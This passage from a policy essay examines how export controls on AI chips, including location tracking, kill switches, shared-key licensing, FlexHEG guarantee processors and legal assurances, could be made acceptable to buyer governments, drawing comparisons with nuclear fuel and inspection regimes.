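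Huizenga's amendment would produce some official data. It would require a yearly assessment of how competitive foreign AI chips are. The Commerce Department could also waive tracking if it burdened American companies too much, provided the department sent Congress a detailed quantitative analysis. The assessment could show that Huawei was gaining customers, but not why.

Surveys of procurement officials could help fill that gap. The official satellite studies surveyed American companies. In the one published in 2014, 223 respondents said the rules had encouraged foreign companies to offer ITAR-free products, but a seller who loses a contract often does not know why and may prefer to blame the government. A chip survey should ask procurement officials what they would pay to avoid tracking, and ask separately about remote disablement.

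Tender records would be even better, because they show what governments paid, not just what they say they would pay. If a ministry rejected an American bid with a licence already approved and paid 20 per cent more for an equivalent system, fear of disablement could account for at most that 20 per cent. The ministry's written reasons would help show how much of the premium was for local jobs, a better loan or earlier delivery.

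## Guarantees that could make the controls acceptable to buyers

A buyer who fears a kill switch can ask for a promise that nobody will use it, or for a chip that doesn't have one. The promise is weaker because governments change. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026), an article on the legal website Lawfare, calls this problem "permanent power, temporary restraint". American sanctions and export-control laws last until Congress repeals them, but a president can withdraw a promise at any time. President Trump, for example, revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety testing on his first day back in office.

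The US government has given up a technical capability before, with GPS. It stopped degrading the civilian signal in 2000 but could have resumed later. In 2007 it committed to building future satellites without that function. For a comparable guarantee on AI chips, outsiders would need a way to confirm that the chips have no kill switch, and there would have to be a way to prevent later updates from adding one.

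### Tracking that can only report

The simplest technical guarantee is a location check that cannot affect the chip. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for authorising chips over 5G mobile networks, points out that landmark servers and Nvidia's fleet software only report a chip's location and leave any action to an exporter, regulator or inspector. Its own design instead builds enforcement into the chip. *The Closing Window* (2026) also recommends requiring new chips to prove their location "in order to function".

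Washington would give up little by accepting tracking that only reports a chip's location, since it cannot switch off exported chips today. It would, however, lose the prospect of stopping smuggled chips remotely. A later firmware update could add a kill switch, so buyers would want a law against adding one. CSIS describes the draft Chip Security Act as prohibiting features that disable a chip without due process. That prohibition would protect buyers, but the committee's March 2026 text says only that the Act does not require a kill switch.

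Firmware that outsiders can inspect would help buyers look for a hidden kill switch, but they would also need proof that the chip runs the published version. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) warns that reviewers can still miss a subtle weakness, and cites long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two published encryption standards.

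Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest also testing about one finished device in every thousand and comparing its circuits with the approved design. If someone had altered 1,000 chips, the chance of catching at least one would be:

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

If someone had altered only 100 chips, enough to compromise a ministry's small cluster, the chance of inspection finding one would be under 10 per cent. Assigning chips to customers at random, as Aarne and Petrie also propose, would make it harder to send altered ones to a chosen ministry. The main burden of inspection would fall on Nvidia, which would have to show its firmware to outsiders. Few ministries could carry out such a review alone, so smaller states would probably need a shared laboratory.

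### Who runs the servers and who sees the records

Avellar and Grunewald expect chip makers to run the landmark servers, and note that anyone who controls a server can falsify its timings. If Kenya's government ran the only server in Nairobi, the US government might suspect it of faking fast replies from chips that had left the country. If Nvidia ran it, Kenya would have no independent evidence to dispute a false alarm.

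Each side could run a server in the same building, test the same chips and call in inspectors if the results differed. A neutral or regional body could run the tests instead. Brazil and Argentina have a similar arrangement for nuclear material. Their joint agency, ABACC, has inspected facilities in both countries alongside the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) since the early 1990s. The servers are cheap, so the main thing Washington would give up is sole control of the evidence.

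Control of the servers matters much more under geofencing, where a failed check stops the chip. Aarne and Petrie note that the servers' owner could decide where chips work, though it could not single out one customer's chips. If a country relied on a foreign-run server and the operator switched that server off, every chip near it could stop working.

Some buyers may accept a location check but object to the other data that a tracking system collects. An agreement could keep that data sealed unless a chip failed a check or went missing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a design, not yet built, for doing this with records of computing work. A device on the data centre's internet connection would store a time-stamped hash of all traffic (a short fingerprint that does not reveal the content). If inspectors later asked, the operator would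 have to show that its declared work matched the stored fingerprints. The device does not depend on a trusted processor in the chip, so it could in principle cover Huawei chips as well as Nvidia's.

Sealed records protect a buyer only if the agreement narrowly defines the suspicion that justifies opening them. Under the committee's Chip Security Act, an inconclusive location check is enough to require a report. If it were also enough to open the records, a poor network connection could expose an honest owner's work.

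### Five key-holders and three signatures

Several governments could share the power to disable a chip, each holding a secret key. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) described a related idea, digital "votes" and "vetoes" over large amounts of computing, and called it speculative.

If five governments hold keys and a chip needs three signatures to renew its operating licence, any three governments can keep the chip running or stop it by refusing to sign. In general, if a licence needs k signatures out of n, it takes n − k + 1 refusals to block it. Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, but in this example that would be two refusals, which would still leave the three signatures needed.

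The chip could instead run until three governments signed an order to stop it. A shutdown would still require three governments, but a failure to respond would no longer count toward it. If a cyberattack or political crisis kept two governments from responding, any one of the other three could stop the chip by refusing a renewal, whereas all three would have to sign a stop order. Buyers should therefore prefer stop orders. Washington would probably prefer renewals, since a smuggler could avoid a stop order by keeping the chip offline.

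The next table shows how the choice of key-holders changes the result when all five governments respond. The countries are only examples.

| Key-holders | Can the US and its allies stop a chip by themselves? | Can governments from the four regions keep it running by themselves? |
|---|---|---|
| US, two allies, India, Brazil | Yes | No |
| US, one ally, Switzerland, India, Brazil | No, they need one more | No, they need one more |
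| US, one ally, India, Brazil, UAE | No, they need one more | Yes |

If governments from these regions held two of five seats, they would have no protection if the other three governments acted together. With three seats, they could block a politically motivated shutdown, but they could also keep smuggled chips running. They would not always vote together, and Pakistan, for example, would gain little security from a key held by India.

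Requiring more signatures to renew a licence makes a chip easier to stop. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) suggests that several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of them, should sign each licence, so that a thief with one stolen key could not forge it. With five regulators, a licence would need four signatures, so two refusals would stop the chip. Aarne and Petrie describe a rule that is safer for buyers, in which any one of several major states can renew the licence, so a chip stops only if all of them refuse. But if China were one of those states, it could license chips smuggled into China, which would defeat Washington's purpose.

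### The FlexHEG proposal

The most detailed plan for shared control is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) gave the plan's aim as "genuinely multilateral control over frontier AI technology". Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) set out the design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a report commissioned by the British research funder ARIA. The design is a fuller version of the sealed enclosure proposed for disabling chips, with a separate control chip called the "guarantee processor".

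The guarantee processor can sign statements about the chip's work without revealing the model involved, for example that the model used less than a certain amount of computing. Software-only methods could in theory prove such claims, but IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* calls them "egregiously expensive" for AI. The chip could also prove that it is inside an allowed area without revealing its exact location.

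FlexHEG chips could work in one of two modes. In verification-only mode, the owner can answer questions or refuse to, and nobody can stop the chip. Petrie and colleagues argue that this mode gives governments no new coercive power. In enforcement mode, the processor blocks any computation that breaks its rules.

In the multilateral version of enforcement mode, every member of a small group of major states or blocs would have to sign any change to the rules. Each version of the rules would expire after perhaps three months, and the chips would lock if no new one arrived. To stop one government from locking every chip by refusing to sign, Aarne and Petrie would let a majority of the group, or even a single member, extend the old version. Smaller states could share one seat. That seat would give them a veto over new rules, but they could use it only if governments as different as Kenya's, Brazil's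 and Pakistan's could agree on how.

Aarne and Petrie also consider what to do if two rival blocs cannot trust a common design. Each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the chip would lock if the two disagreed. A country outside both blocs could trust both processors together as long as the blocs did not collude. This arrangement protects well against a secret backdoor in one processor but poorly against a shutdown, because either bloc might be able to lock the chip by making its processor disagree.

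A fallback set of rules would protect buyers better by letting chips whose rules had expired still run small jobs and previously approved models. A hospital's AI system might then keep working during a dispute between governments. Aarne and Petrie expect such a fallback to be very hard to build into early versions.

FlexHEG could also address India's complaint about Fable 5. A developer could place a model on another country's FlexHEG chips, where users could run it privately but could not copy it or remove its safeguards, and the developer could not take it back. The American government would have to allow the transfer, and would lose the ability to withdraw a model that later proved dangerous.

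FlexHEG is not close to ready. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. In April 2026 Ansari still judged that FlexHEG needed research and development. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss quicker routes, such as changing a chip's firmware or using the server's network card as the guarantee processor. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a call for research proposals, likewise favours updates and retrofits that could be in use within one to five years. Petrie and colleagues accept that early versions may be less secure.

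Even a finished FlexHEG could not detect a user's intentions, because the same computation can find a software flaw whether the user wants to repair it or exploit it. Aarne and Petrie raise the more serious danger that a major state might secretly find a way around the rules, then refuse to sign the update that would block it. The rules would still restrict everyone else's chips. States without chip factories would suffer most, because they could not make replacements.

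### Assurances, notice and compensation

Legal guarantees could arrive sooner because they need no new hardware. The Trump administration has promised the UAE continued access to American chips as long as it meets the agreed security terms. Chavez reports that officials called this promise "ironclad" after a meeting in spring 2026. The promise is more specific than the spoken assurance India received, which may not cover chips at all. But it is not a law, and because it concerns supply, it does not directly rule out disabling chips the UAE already has. It still has some force because it is public, and breaking it would damage Washington's reputation.

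Chavez proposes rules for American cutoffs in general. Under these rules, the US government could cut off a trusted partner only for listed reasons, such as sanctions evasion or diversion of technology. It would normally have to give notice, name the law it was using and let the partner fix the problem first. Essential services such as health care would keep running throughout. At present, the US government can revoke an export licence without notice.

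Giving buyers notice before a cutoff is risky for Washington, because a smuggler could use the time to move chips. Chavez would allow faster action in narrowly defined emergencies, but a government that wanted to act quickly could apply that exception too broadly. A buyer would also want an independent body to hear its appeal before the cutoff, since an appeal to the agency that gave the order would be worth much less. Chavez would start with contracts under the American AI Exports Program, which promotes packages of American AI technology abroad, and later write the rules into law. These protections would cover only "allies and trusted partners", so Pakistan and many African states might get nothing.

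Compensation would make a cutoff expensive for the government that ordered it, but a refund would not be enough for many buyers. If a $100 million system failed and the total loss was three times its price, as in the earlier purchase model, a refund would cover only a third of the loss. A government willing to break a supply promise might also refuse to pay. Depositing the money with a neutral bank in advance would reduce that risk, but it would not restore interrupted services, such as a hospital's computer systems.

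### What nuclear buyers learned

Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty agree to let the IAEA check their nuclear material. Ansari notes that the IAEA works by consent and cannot switch off a nuclear plant. Its inspectors count declared material and use cameras in containers that would reveal tampering. Similar inspections could cover AI chips without any new circuits, and Scher and Thiergart think these inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed access. But inspectors can miss what a government hides. Avellar and Grunewald partly blame the IAEA's early focus on individual facilities for its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

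The treaty also treats states unequally, because it does not require the five nuclear-armed states it recognises to accept the full inspections that other members must accept. The Chip Security Act would be similarly unequal because it would require tracking of exported chips but not of those that stay in American data centres.

Control over reactor fuel is similar to a kill switch, because a reactor eventually stops without new fuel. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply India's Tarapur reactors for thirty years. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and four years later Congress passed a law requiring most buyers to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. India refused, so American supplies ended in the early 1980s and France took over. India complained that a new American law had overridden a signed agreement. Chip buyers have the same reason to worry that a later Congress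 could override any guarantee they receive.

Supplier countries later offered to guarantee other states' supply of reactor fuel, partly to discourage them from building enrichment plants, which can also make material for bombs. Many non-nuclear states feared that accepting would weaken their right to make their own fuel, and that the suppliers would attach political conditions. When the IAEA's board approved an international fuel bank in 2010, Brazil, Argentina and South Africa abstained. The UAE and Kuwait helped pay for the bank, which opened in Kazakhstan in 2019. A country that meets its inspection duties can apply to the bank for fuel if its supply fails and it cannot buy elsewhere.

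A reserve of AI chips would work less well than a uranium reserve, because uranium keeps for decades and chips are outdated within a few years. If chips needed operating licences, a neutral body could hold licences signed in advance and release them when an issuer cut off a buyer for reasons unrelated to smuggling. Buyers would value this arrangement because the issuer would have to give up the final decision on cutoffs, but Washington might refuse it for the same reason.

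### Who has a seat

India's request and the UAE's supply promise show that governments in these regions can raise such terms with Washington, though each acted alone. Brazil instead asked for a perpetual software licence in its supercomputer tender.

Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, proposes shared hardware control in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). The paper, which does not come from Brazil's national government, supports FlexHEG-type chips overseen by an institution similar to the IAEA. It argues that poorer countries need open-weight models because they cannot train their own, and that checks in the hardware would be better than restricting access to the models. On this view, hardware controls could increase a country's independence, provided no single foreign government ran them.

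Most verification proposals give a smaller role to states that are not at the frontier of AI development. Scher and Thiergart suggest reading their report as an answer to how the United States and China could check each other. They also note that if chips are concentrated in fewer countries, fewer governments' cooperation is essential. In the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the United States and China each run their own verification effort.

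Other plans would affect these states more directly. Under Belfield's (2024) proposal in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a country could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its AI regulation. A published standard could be fairer than leaving the decision to Washington, but a state without a working AI regulator might be unable to buy the chips. *The Closing Window* would go further by limiting small buyers' direct purchases and steering them towards rented computing. A ministry could then be unable to own a few GPUs for its most sensitive work.

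The choice of forum also determines which states take part. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that a council under the G7, the OECD or the UN could set worldwide rules for chip exports. Of these, only the UN includes states from all four regions. The G7 has no members from them, and the OECD has only Mexico, Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica.

These governments may not have prepared their own positions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) looked for rules requiring independent testing of AI models before release, backed by an international body with the power to audit, and found none in the jurisdictions it studied. The survey covered models, and chip verification is newer and more technical, so negotiators from these regions may have to start from drafts written in Washington, London or Beijing.
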